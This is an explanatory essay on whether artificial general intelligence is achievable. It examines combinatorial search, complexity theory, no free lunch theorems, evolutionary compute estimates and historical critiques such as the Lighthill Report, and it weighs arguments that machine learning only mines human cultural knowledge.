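# Whether artificial general intelligence is achievable: combinatorial search, human culture and machine learning

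## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and carry out the range of intellectual tasks people can. The field of artificial intelligence has had this ambition from the start. In 1955 John McCarthy and colleagues proposed a summer workshop on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that machines would, within a "visible future", handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. People have disagreed ever since about whether anyone can build such a machine.

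One argument for doubting that artificial general intelligence is achievable starts from the fact that hard problems have far more possible solutions than anyone could try. People nonetheless build aircraft and cure infections, because each generation passes its discoveries to the next. On this view, machine learning extracts those discoveries from the records people have left, so its successes depend on earlier human work and do not amount to general intelligence.

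The computer scientist Joanna Bryson makes nearly all of this argument in a chapter for BBVA OpenMind, *The Past Decade and Future of AI's Impact on Society*. An agent with a hundred possible actions already has 10,000 two-step plans, and Bryson concludes that no scale of intelligence could easily conquer the space of possible strategies. Many searchers working at once can do better if they can divide the problem between them, recognise a solution and tell each other about it. Language makes people unusually good at this. Machine learning then "mines" what humanity and nature have already found, and Bryson expected the gains from mining to level off soon, once machines and people shared the same boundary of knowledge. Bryson calls AGI "obviously a myth". *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bryson, 2020) adds a physical reason for reusing earlier discoveries.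 Computation takes time, space and energy, so anyone who must act in the moment relies on computation already done.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Solving problems in general is search, which means generating candidate solutions and testing them until one is good enough.
2. The search spaces of hard problems (the sets of all candidates) are too large to search.
3. People cope by inheriting solutions that others found, through communication and culture.
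4. Machine learning draws on those inherited solutions.
5. Therefore machine learning does not produce general intelligence.

Premises 1 and 2 are about the mathematics of problems, and proofs can settle parts of them. Premise 3 is about people, and the evidence for it comes from fields such as anthropology and psychology. Premise 4 is about machines, and the evidence about them changes from month to month. The conclusion also needs the unlisted assumption that a system which relies on other people's solutions does not count as generally intelligent.

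Some published positions accept some of these premises and reject others. *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a plan for building AGI, starts from premise 1. It defines intelligence as a tool that "searches for solutions", and it treats acquired skills and good teachers as ways to narrow the search. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept much of premise 2 as well. They grant that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually every domain, including chess, except toy problems. But they credit progress to better guidance of the search and think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence.

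Some supporters of premise 3 do not draw the argument's conclusion. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) traces cumulative culture, the build-up of knowledge over generations beyond what any individual could invent, to the limits of human communication. People cannot copy the contents of one mind into another, so they develop institutions that accumulate what each person has learned. Machines can transfer data and states of computation directly, so they need not share this limit.

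In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) holds a strong form of premise 4 and doubts premise 1. He calls the dependence of AI models on people "anthropogenic debt". He lists seventeen things that people contribute to a generative model's success, from the training data and the number of layers to the wording of the prompt, and one that the machine contributes, the adjustment of its parameters. His doubt about search comes from insight problems, in which solvers cannot measure their progress step by step until they see the problem differently. One such problem asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. A searcher could try one arrangement after another, and a full board has more than 12 million. But the two missing corners have the same colour, and every domino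 covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work. The same reasoning applies to larger boards, where a searcher would have to start again. Roitblat still thinks general intelligence may be achievable, through inventions that nobody has yet made.

### What counts as general

Definitions of AGI differ mostly in the standard they set. Genewein and colleagues require roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks, while Roitblat requires the full range of human problem solving. In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) requires a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter dropped the human comparison and measured intelligence as average performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy argues that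 humans are not general intelligences.

Bryson's verdict depends on how artificial general intelligence is defined. The "myth" in Bryson's chapter for BBVA OpenMind covers two kinds of machine, one that can learn anything without limits and one that is human-like. Bryson rejects the first because no intelligence will solve every problem, and thinks the second very improbable because a machine would have different motivations from ours. A machine that could do the intellectual tasks people do, but had limits and lacked human motives, would fit neither description.

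### Search and its costs

Bennett's example of search is planning a route on a map. A planner can try every single turn, then every sequence of two turns, then of three, until one ends at the destination. This is blind search, since it uses no knowledge of where good candidates are likely to lie. Guided search uses such knowledge, which can be a rule of thumb (a heuristic) or an estimate learned from experience. For example, a planner that first extends the routes ending nearest the destination may never examine most of the others. Bennett notes that one can, in theory, frame any problem as a search problem. But each extra turn multiplies the number of routes, and computer scientists call this exponential growth a combinatorial explosion.

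Computer scientists compare methods by running time, the number of steps a method needs as the problem gets bigger. Finding a name in an unsorted list of *n* names takes at most *n* steps. Trying every setting of *n* on-off switches takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra switch doubles the work. By convention, a method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The convention is rough, because a method is too slow to be practical if the power is large enough, but it correctly classes the list search as fast and the switch search as slow.

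Some problems have solutions that are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, slow to find. One example is deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to a given target. Checking a proposed selection only takes addition, but no known method quickly finds a correct one for every list. This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

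NP-hardness is a fact about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed, no method is fast on every instance of an NP-hard problem, but the instances people typically meet may be easier. Scheduling is intractable in general, yet Bryson mentions that industry has long used machine learning to produce schedules. Genewein and colleagues observe more generally that approximate solutions often perform well with far less computing than worst-case complexity bounds would suggest.

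A particular problem may also have structure that makes it easy. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the example of satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables meets a list of conditions. SAT is NP-hard in general, but a fast method always works when each condition involves only two variables. Showing that a specific problem is intractable therefore takes more than showing that it belongs to a hard family.

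### Learned models

In machine learning, a model is a program that turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the outputs approximate those in a set of examples. For instance, a photo-sorting model starts with arbitrary parameters and ends with ones that label most of the example photographs correctly. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Learning is therefore also a search through the space of possible models, guided by the error, and Genewein and colleagues describe learning as a search.

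The examples come from a training distribution, meaning the range of possible cases and how often each occurs. In chess games between people, for example, illegal moves hardly ever occur and familiar openings occur constantly, so a model learning from these games has a far more orderly task than one predicting random moves. The same model may do badly if the rules change, because its examples came from the old game.

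Many different rules can fit the same finite set of examples, so the examples alone cannot determine the right output for a new input. A learner also needs an inductive bias, which makes it prefer one rule to another. Convolutional neural networks, a design for handling images, apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, on the assumption that an ear looks the same wherever it appears. Guerzhoy credits this bias with the first success on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Bryson uses "bias" in a similar sense to describe how each species' evolutionary history determines which tiny part of the possible solutions that species explores.

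### Three senses of "achievable"

People who call AGI achievable, or deny it, can mean different things. They may mean achievable in principle, that is, some machine could have general intelligence, however much time, energy and hardware it needed. They may mean achievable with realistic resources, which are those people have or could plausibly get. Or they may mean achievable by learning from human data, such as text and records of what people do. The conclusion of the numbered argument is about machine learning, so it bears most directly on this last meaning. Premise 2 is about resources.

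Something can be possible in principle but far from feasible in practice. Genewein and colleagues discuss AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and plans accordingly. No computer can run AIXI itself, but programs can approximate it, and the approximations improve with more computing. For brute-force versions, however, the resources needed for each gain grow so quickly that these programs are mainly of theoretical interest.

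Arguments that AGI is impossible also need to be sorted by whether they show practical or logical impossibility. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI cannot succeed because nobody can perfectly model the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they have shown AGI to be practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, but not logically impossible.

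Human beings are evidence about the resources that general intelligence needs. Cognitive scientists generally assume that people have only those mental capacities that their limited resources can deliver in a realistic time. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls this the Tractable Cognition thesis. A theory that implies an everyday inference would take millions of years must be wrong about how people make it. If the thesis holds, a process as capable as a human mind can run in a realistic time on limited resources, at least in a brain. Finding a program that does the same may be much harder than running it.

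In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a proof that finding a program whose behaviour is approximately human is NP-hard. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw error-free samples of what people do in different situations and may use any machine learning method, present or future. The program only has to beat chance by some meaningful margin to count as approximately human. Guerzhoy disputes that the proof applies to human behaviour, but what follows assumes, for the sake of argument, that it does.

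AGI would still be possible in principle, because van Rooij and colleagues assume that cognition is a form of computation. It follows, as they say, that an algorithm with human-like behaviour exists, namely whichever one produces the behaviour in Dr. Ingenia's samples. They object to people who conclude from the existence of such an algorithm that it could soon be built, and they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". The proof also concerns only one way of getting the algorithm, which is to infer it from samples of behaviour. An engineer who worked it out from the anatomy of the brain would be solving a different problem, and the theorem does not show how hard that problem is.

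## How fast the possibilities multiply

Premise 2 of the argument, that the search spaces of hard problems are too large to search, is based on counting possible sequences of steps. Suppose a searcher has *b* choices at each step and a solution takes *d* steps. There are *b* possible first steps, *b* × *b* sequences of two steps, and *b*ᵈ sequences of *d* steps. Computer scientists picture these sequences as a tree that splits into *b* branches at every step. The total, including the shorter sequences, is (*b*ᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(*b* − 1). With two or more choices per step, this is less than twice *b*ᵈ, so more than half of all the sequences are *d* steps long.

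Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) assume in *The Mathematics of AI Winters* that a chess player has about 35 legal moves in each position and that a game lasts 80 moves, counting White's and Black's separately. That gives 35⁸⁰, or about 10¹²³, possible games. A computer that checked a billion billion games a second would need about 10⁹⁸ years to check them all. Faster hardware barely helps, because a machine 35 times as fast can look only one move further ahead in the same time.

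A chess program can skip some of the tree without any risk of error. Suppose White has found a move that leads at worst to an even position, then sees that Black can answer a second move by winning the queen for nothing. The second move is already worse than the first, whatever Black's other 34 replies lead to, so the program does not need to examine them. This method, alpha-beta pruning, always finds a move as good as the full search would. It saves most when the program tries the best moves first, which requires guessing them before the search. One good reply is then enough to reject each inferior move, so at every second level the program follows a single branch instead of *b*. The number of final positions falls from about *b*ᵈ to about *b*^(*d*/2), which lets the program look twice as far ahead with the same amount of searching. Looking four moves ahead in chess, a full search reaches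 1,500,625 final positions, and alpha-beta pruning at best reaches 2,449. For the whole game, the best case is still about 6 × 10⁶¹.

### What feedback is worth

How long a search takes depends on the feedback it gets as well as the size of the search space. A lock with 20 dials and ten settings on each has 10²⁰ combinations. If the lock gives no feedback until it opens, a searcher may have to try them all, which takes over 3,000 years at a billion tries a second. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the searcher can solve the dials one at a time and needs at most 10 × 20 = 200 tries.

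In intermediate cases, the lock clicks only when a whole group of *k* dials is right. Each of the 20/*k* groups then takes up to 10ᵏ tries.

| Dials per click | Most tries needed | Time at a billion tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10²⁰ | about 3,170 years |
| 10 | 20 billion | 20 seconds |
| 5 | 400,000 | 0.4 milliseconds |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1 microsecond |
| 1 | 200 | 0.2 microseconds |

A single click when half the dials are set correctly shortens the search from three thousand years to twenty seconds. This works only if the click is reliable and the right setting of one dial doesn't depend on dials not yet turned. Chess violates the second condition, since a move that wins a queen may lose the game ten moves later. Roitblat's insight problems give no sign of partial progress.

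The number of solutions matters too. If one candidate in a million is good enough, a blind search will take about a million tries on average, whether the space holds a billion candidates or 10¹²³. Premise 2 therefore requires a large space in which good candidates are rare and little about the space helps a search find them.

Computer programs look like a bad case on both counts. A program is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so there are 2ⁿ programs of length *n*. At 100 bits, the length of about a dozen typed characters, there are 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs, and checking them all at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years. Some would also run forever, and no general method can identify all of these in advance, so a searcher has to give each program a time limit. Changing a single bit of a working program can break it completely, which leaves the searcher with little feedback.

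### From Ashby to Lighthill

In 1956, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), described intelligence as a kind of search. His essay *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, which appears in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, starts from the observation that possible answers are easy to produce. A child who doodles for long enough will write cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1. By Ashby's calculation, the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the same equation, in a suitable code, over a hundred thousand times a second. But the child can't leave out the wrong equations. For Ashby, getting an answer means selecting it from the possibilities, and a genius is someone who selects unusually well.

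Ashby argued that a machine can therefore be more intelligent than its designer. The designer specifies a test that a solution must pass, and the machine does the much larger job of finding something that passes it. Ashby compared this to a person who chooses between two plumbers and leaves a secretary to find that plumber's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory.

Ashby saw that the most serious objection to such a machine was the time it would need, and used chess to illustrate this. With ten men on each side and six squares open to each man, Ashby counted 6⁴⁰ ways for White and Black to make two moves each. A machine that examined a million a second would take nearly a billion billion years. The figure is far too high, because it assumes that all ten men move at every turn. A player moves only one man per turn, so has 60 options rather than 6¹⁰. Four turns then give about 13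 million lines of play, which the same machine would examine in 13 seconds. Ashby called the calculation "very crude", and the rest of the essay gives reasons why such estimates tend to be too high.

The clicking lock illustrates the most powerful of these. If a problem has *n* parts with *k* options each, a searcher who must test whole combinations has *k*ⁿ to try, but one who can test each part separately needs at most *k* × *n* tests. For a thousand parts with a hundred options each, testing the parts separately takes 100,000 tests, or a little over a day at one test a second. Testing every combination at that rate would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years, or about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years on a machine a trillion times as fast.

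Knowledge also shortens a search. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier located Neptune by calculation in months, while a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. Natural laws rule out many combinations. In much of engineering, small changes in a design have small effects, so a designer can test a few values and infer the rest. Ashby thought problems in which good candidates are scattered with no pattern were rare. For those problems, no method beats random search, a point that the no free lunch theorems later made precise.

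At the other extreme, if each test eliminates half of the remaining candidates, finding one in 10²⁰ takes only 67 tests. Ashby concluded that the exponential figure was an upper limit and not enough to discredit the method. But he only guessed that social and economic problems, the essay's main concern, would split into separate parts.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus cited the same exponential growth as an argument against the field. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, described a pattern of early success followed by stagnation in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. A draughts program could look as many as twenty moves ahead because forced captures and blocked pieces limit the possible moves. Chess has no comparable limits, and the chess program of Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old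 novice in 1960. Dreyfus wrote that every known rule of thumb for pruning the tree either threw away some good moves or left the tree free to grow exponentially.

People seemed to avoid the difficulty, since a human chess player considers fewer than a hundred positions before moving. Dreyfus examined a record of a player thinking aloud. The player first noticed that an opposing rook had no defender, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", and only then worked through possible moves, which he called "counting out". Dreyfus asked why, if zeroing in were a fast, unconscious search, the player would break it off to continue slowly and consciously. He accepted that the possibilities multiply too fast to search (premise 2 of the numbered argument) but denied that all thinking is search (premise 1).

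His evidence about chess no longer holds. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, and AlphaZero later learned by playing itself which moves to examine. This is something like zeroing in, but it is part of a search.

In Britain the argument affected funding. The Science Research Council, which paid for much university science, was receiving more and more requests to support AI and asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view. Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field, according to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He spent two months on the survey. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) gave one general cause for the field's disappointments, "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". In automatic theorem proving,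 for instance, the explosion quickly cancelled out any gain from faster computers.

Lighthill also anticipated premise 4. He argued that the only methods that worked on general problems were heuristic, by which he meant that the program stored a large amount of human experience with that type of problem. A program searching for a route through a network of states needed a person's estimate of how close each state was to the goal. He called this dependence on human intelligence a serious setback to the more extreme versions of "the AI philosophy".

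The report led British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. Historians call the downturn of the 1970s the first AI winter. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar argue that mathematical limits contributed to it, but do not claim that these were the only cause. Money, hardware and inflated promises also played a part.

Lighthill judged handwriting recognition "completely out of reach" and doubted that machine translation would ever be versatile enough to sell. Ordinary phones now recognise handwriting and translate text. The number of combinations has not changed since 1973, so that number alone could not justify his forecasts. His remark about human experience has held up better, because the programs that do these tasks learned from examples that people produced.

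### What hardness theorems leave open

NP-hardness results look like a firmer basis for premise 2 than a count of possibilities, because they cover every method, including ones nobody has invented. In 1992, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published one about machine learning. They showed that, for a neural network with two hidden units and one output unit, deciding whether any setting of the parameters classifies a given list of examples correctly is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and that a proposed answer is quick to check. This is consistent with engineers routinely training networks with billions of parameters, because the theorem is about the worst case, as Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar stress. Engineers also usually have easier aims, such as a low error rather than a perfect fit, and they can choose a larger network.

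Satisfiability (SAT), the first problem proved NP-complete, shows how far theory and practice can diverge. With *n* variables, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign "true" and "false", but modern SAT solvers can rule out many of these at once. A solver picks a value for one variable and works out which other values this forces. It continues until it either satisfies every condition or reaches a contradiction. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the earlier choices responsible, adds a new condition that forbids that combination, and goes back to the point where the combination arose. If the new condition involves ten variables, it eliminates one in 1,024 of all possible assignments, including huge numbers that the solver has never examined. Chip designers use these solvers to look for errors in circuits, solving problems with up to millions of variables.

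Mathematicians also use SAT solvers. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to prove that every way of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue includes three numbers of the same colour that satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ such colourings, and the solver took about two days on 800 processor cores.

The same technique fails on some much smaller problems. One example is placing 21 pigeons in 20 holes with no two sharing. A person can see by counting that this is impossible. A solver that only learns conditions in the way just described has no way to count, and a theorem that Armin Haken proved in 1985 implies that the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Roitblat's dominoes on the cut-down checkerboard are hard for it in the same way. The difficulty of a problem therefore depends on the method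 as well as the number of candidates, and a better representation can eliminate the exponential growth.

The theorems also rest on an unproved assumption. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, was still open in early December 2026. A proof that P = NP could undermine premise 2 for all such problems, provided that the methods for solving them were also fast in practice. A proof that P ≠ NP would establish that no method solves an NP-hard problem quickly on every instance. But as far as anyone knows, people can't do this either, and they count as generally intelligent by the definition of AGI, so this limit would not show that machines will fall short of people.

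### Evolution as a search

General intelligence has arisen at least once without a designer. Mutations occur regardless of whether they will be useful, so evolution is the nearest thing to a blind search known to have produced a human mind. The scale of evolution gives some idea of the resources such a search requires.

In *What is Thought?* (2004), the physicist Eric Baum very roughly estimated that evolution ran through about 10³⁵ creatures on the way to human beings. Palermo (2020) quotes the passage in *Book Review*. If each creature had tested one program, that would have been enough to try every program up to about 116 bits long. Elsewhere in the book Baum allows for 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures, but this range moves the limit only from about 100 bits to about 133. Baum put the program in human DNA at about 80 million bits, after discounting most of the genome's raw 6 billion. The number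 of possible programs of that length has about 24 million digits.

So evolution cannot have worked by trying every possible genome. Baum considered a hypothetical search that finds the best *n*-bit program after examining only *n*⁴ candidates. For 80 million bits, that is about 4 × 10³¹ candidates, which evolution could have examined. The fourth power is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how evolution's search scales, but it shows how much more slowly the number of candidates must have grown than 2ⁿ.

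Palermo suggests that evolution actually worked by hill climbing, in which a searcher makes a small change to a working solution, keeps the change if it helps and repeats. Mutation makes the changes blindly, and survival shows which ones help. Because each change is tested in a complete, working creature, natural selection can preserve it without solving the rest of the problem again.

Baum argued that evolution also improved how it searched. Animals have genes that act as switches for whole structures, such as one that in effect means "build an eye here". Once these existed, a single mutation could lengthen a leg or enlarge a brain, whereas earlier mutations had mostly made meaningless chemical changes. Sexual reproduction let useful genes from different ancestors combine in one creature.

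The comparison between evolution and a search for a program is limited because, as Palermo points out, evolution has no fixed target. Palermo also asks whether humans are fitter than ants, of which there are about 10¹⁶. Keeping whatever survives is easier than finding the best program of a given length, because many outcomes would suffice, and human intelligence was only one of them.

### The computing power to repeat it

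In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimate how much computing power it would take to rerun evolution on a computer. They count neurons instead of creatures, arguing that engineers can skip the billions of years before nervous systems existed. They assume 10¹⁹ insects, each with the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiply by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. Simulating a billion years of this activity within one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the model of each neuron is. (Their inputs imply a lower end nearer 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer of the day could perform 10¹⁶, and they concluded that even another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

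The best-known later version is the "evolution anchor" in a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, Cotra treated computing power as a key bottleneck and used biology to estimate how much transformative AI would need. For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first animals with neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by about 10²⁵ operations per second for all animal nervous systems combined. Cotra regarded the result, 10⁴¹ operations, as an upper limit. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors report*, lowered this limit to 2 × 10⁴⁰ but warned that some of the inputs are uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

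By comparison, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the largest known training run as of mid-2026, for the language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times larger. Epoch AI also found that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace continued, which would take enormous amounts of money and electricity, training runs would reach 10⁴¹ operations in about twenty years.

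Engineers would not have to reproduce evolution's inefficiencies, however. Shulman and Bostrom note that evolution was not directed at intelligence. Much of it involved other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept occurring. Intelligence also had drawbacks, such as a brain that needed more energy and a longer childhood, that often outweighed its benefits. Avoiding all this might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they found no good way to tell which. But a computer would also have to simulate the animals' surroundings, which already existed in nature, and simulating them down to the level of particles would be hopeless. Shulman and Bostrom think that simpler, purpose-built surroundings would probably work better anyway.

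### Whether evolution was lucky

All these estimates assume that one planet's worth of evolution is normally enough to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom question this with two scenarios. In one, intelligence evolves fairly easily, and most planets with life produce it. In the other, it takes extraordinary luck, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces it. In both, anyone who wonders how hard the search was lives on a planet where it succeeded, so human existence alone does not show that it was easy. If the second scenario is true, Baum's 10³⁵ creatures are a tiny part of the search, most of which failed on other planets.

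Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for theories on which there are many observers like you. This raises the odds of the easy scenario over the hard one by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some readers will object to settling a question about evolution this way. Under the self-sampling assumption, you instead reason as if you were chosen at random from all observers. All observers see that intelligence evolved, so this fact favours neither scenario.

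Someone who accepts the self-sampling assumption can still learn from facts that observers would not necessarily have seen. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses developed memory and tool use separately from our line, and so did crows and elephants. If getting from simple nerves to clever animals required astonishing luck, several lines would be unlikely to have done it. But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and the evolution of neurons may have been the lucky step. Their brains may also work in ways that could never scale up to human intelligence.

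The timing of human evolution is a second clue to how hard intelligence was to evolve. Suppose people have an hour to pick a series of locks, some of which would normally take days. Those who finish will have spent about the same time on each hard lock, and they will typically have about that much time left. Humans appeared with roughly a billion of Earth's five and a half billion habitable years left, which suggests that our history included only a few highly improbable steps. With seven such steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. The same model suggests that at most one improbable step happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom judge that the self-sampling assumption gives mixed and perhaps moderate support to the view that intelligence was not extremely hard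 to evolve.

Even if evolution was very lucky to find a first working design, engineers do not have to repeat its search, because they can study the brains that resulted. They can also use better feedback. A creature's survival or death gives only one signal about its whole genome, whereas gradient descent gives a separate correction for every parameter of a model.

The language models of 2026 do a wide range of intellectual work after training runs that used trillions of times less computation than the evolution anchor. But they learned from text by people whose brains had already evolved and who had learned most of what they knew from others. Their success shows that a machine can acquire many human abilities without repeating evolution, but it doesn't show how much a machine could discover without learning from humans.

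## Whether any method can be general

Guidance shortens a search only if it suits the problem. A route planner can save time by extending whichever route ends nearest the destination, but someone guessing the combination of a lock has no such guide if the lock doesn't show which guesses are close. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved an extreme version of this point in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Averaged over all possible problems, no search method does better or worse than random guessing. Some researchers have concluded that no intelligence, human or artificial, can be general.

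### The theorem in miniature

The theorem is about searches in which the only way to learn about a candidate is to test it. In a small example, a searcher looks for a 1 among three candidates, A, B and C, each worth 0 or 1. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to assign the values, each called a function. The table shows how many tests each of two searchers needs if they try the candidates in different orders.

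| Values of A, B, C | Tests in the order A, B, C | Tests in the order C, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | no 1 to find | no 1 to find |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both searchers find a 1 within one test for four of the functions, within two tests for six, and within three tests for seven. Starting with C takes three fewer tests in total on two functions and three more in total on three others.

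Every other order gives the same totals. Whichever candidate is tested first, it is worth 1 in four of the eight functions. If it is worth 0, four functions remain possible, and each untested candidate is worth 1 in two of them. If the second candidate is also worth 0, two functions remain, and the last candidate is worth 1 in one of them. Using the first result to choose the second candidate doesn't help, because that result gives no information about the untested candidates.

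The same reasoning works for any finite search. With *n* candidates and *k* possible values there are *k*ⁿ functions, and after *m* tests *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ of them still fit the results. Among those, each untested candidate takes every value equally often, so earlier results don't help predict later ones. So, averaged over all *k*ⁿ functions, a method that always climbs towards higher values is no better at finding the highest one than a method that always descends.

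Learning from examples has the same limit. If someone knows the values of A and B and must predict C, two functions fit what they know, one giving C the value 0 and the other giving it 1. Wolpert had already proved that if all ways of sorting things into two classes are equally likely, every learner is right about unseen examples half the time on average.

The theorem measures the number of tests, not computing time. It also doesn't cover methods that reject many candidates at once by examining partial solutions, as SAT solvers do.

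### Which problems occur

The proof gives every function equal weight, and almost all functions are noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. A very short program can output a million zeros, but a million coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of flips, since fewer than one in a million strings of a given length have a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string itself.

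If some functions never occur, some search methods usually do better than others. For example, if the searcher only ever meets 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1, testing C first always succeeds. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, when the functions in a set are equally likely, all methods perform equally if and only if shuffling a function's values among the candidates always gives a function in the set. Few sets meet this condition. With three candidates, 15 of the 255 possible sets of functions do, and with four candidates, 31 of 65,535. Real problems are unlikely to meet it either. If you shuffled the heights of all the points on a map of the Alps, the result would not look like any landscape on Earth.

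The theorem still matters even though the world has structure. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the equal weighting was never meant to describe the world, but argues that structure alone does not justify any particular method. A world that supplies only 1, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0 has as much structure as one that supplies only 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1, but testing C first is a mistake in the second. The methods tie again when averaged over all the ways a world could favour some functions over others.

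Wolpert imagines two scientists who choose between learning methods by testing them on data they have held back. One then uses the method that predicted these data best, and the other uses the worst. Averaged over all possible functions, the second scientist does as well as the first. Preferring the first scientist's approach, as everyone does, therefore requires an assumption about the world. This is a form of David Hume's problem of how past experience can justify predictions.

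So anyone who gives this reply has to name a structure that the world has and a method can use. Goldblum and colleagues name simplicity. They trained neural networks designed for photographs on tables of data, such as records of airline delays, by turning each column into a pixel. The tables had no spatial layout to exploit, but the networks still learned the real labels more readily than random ones. The language model GPT-3 gave simple number sequences far higher probability than complicated ones, and untrained language models with random parameters also gave the simple sequences higher probability. This bias toward simplicity helps explain why one network design, the transformer, now handles images and text that once needed separate designs.

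These experiments are consistent with the theorem, since a preference for simple explanations is itself an assumption. They are evidence that the assumption suits many kinds of data that people care about. Some problems, such as guessing a long random password, have no usable structure, but people can't solve those either. The theorem applies to human learners as much as to machines, so it cannot show that machines must fall short of people.

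### Whether people are general

The engineer François Chollet drew a stronger conclusion in a 2017 essay against the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself. He wrote that the theorem shows there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that human intelligence is specialised in being human, as an octopus's is in being an octopus. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this use of the theorem "not a promising sign".

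Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a fuller answer in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), using coin flips as an example. One predictor always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. A second predictor uses Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of heads at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. Its estimate starts at one half, rises to 5/6 after four heads in a row, and approaches the true chance for a coin with any bias. But if the flips repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person notices the pattern and predicts nearly every flip correctly.

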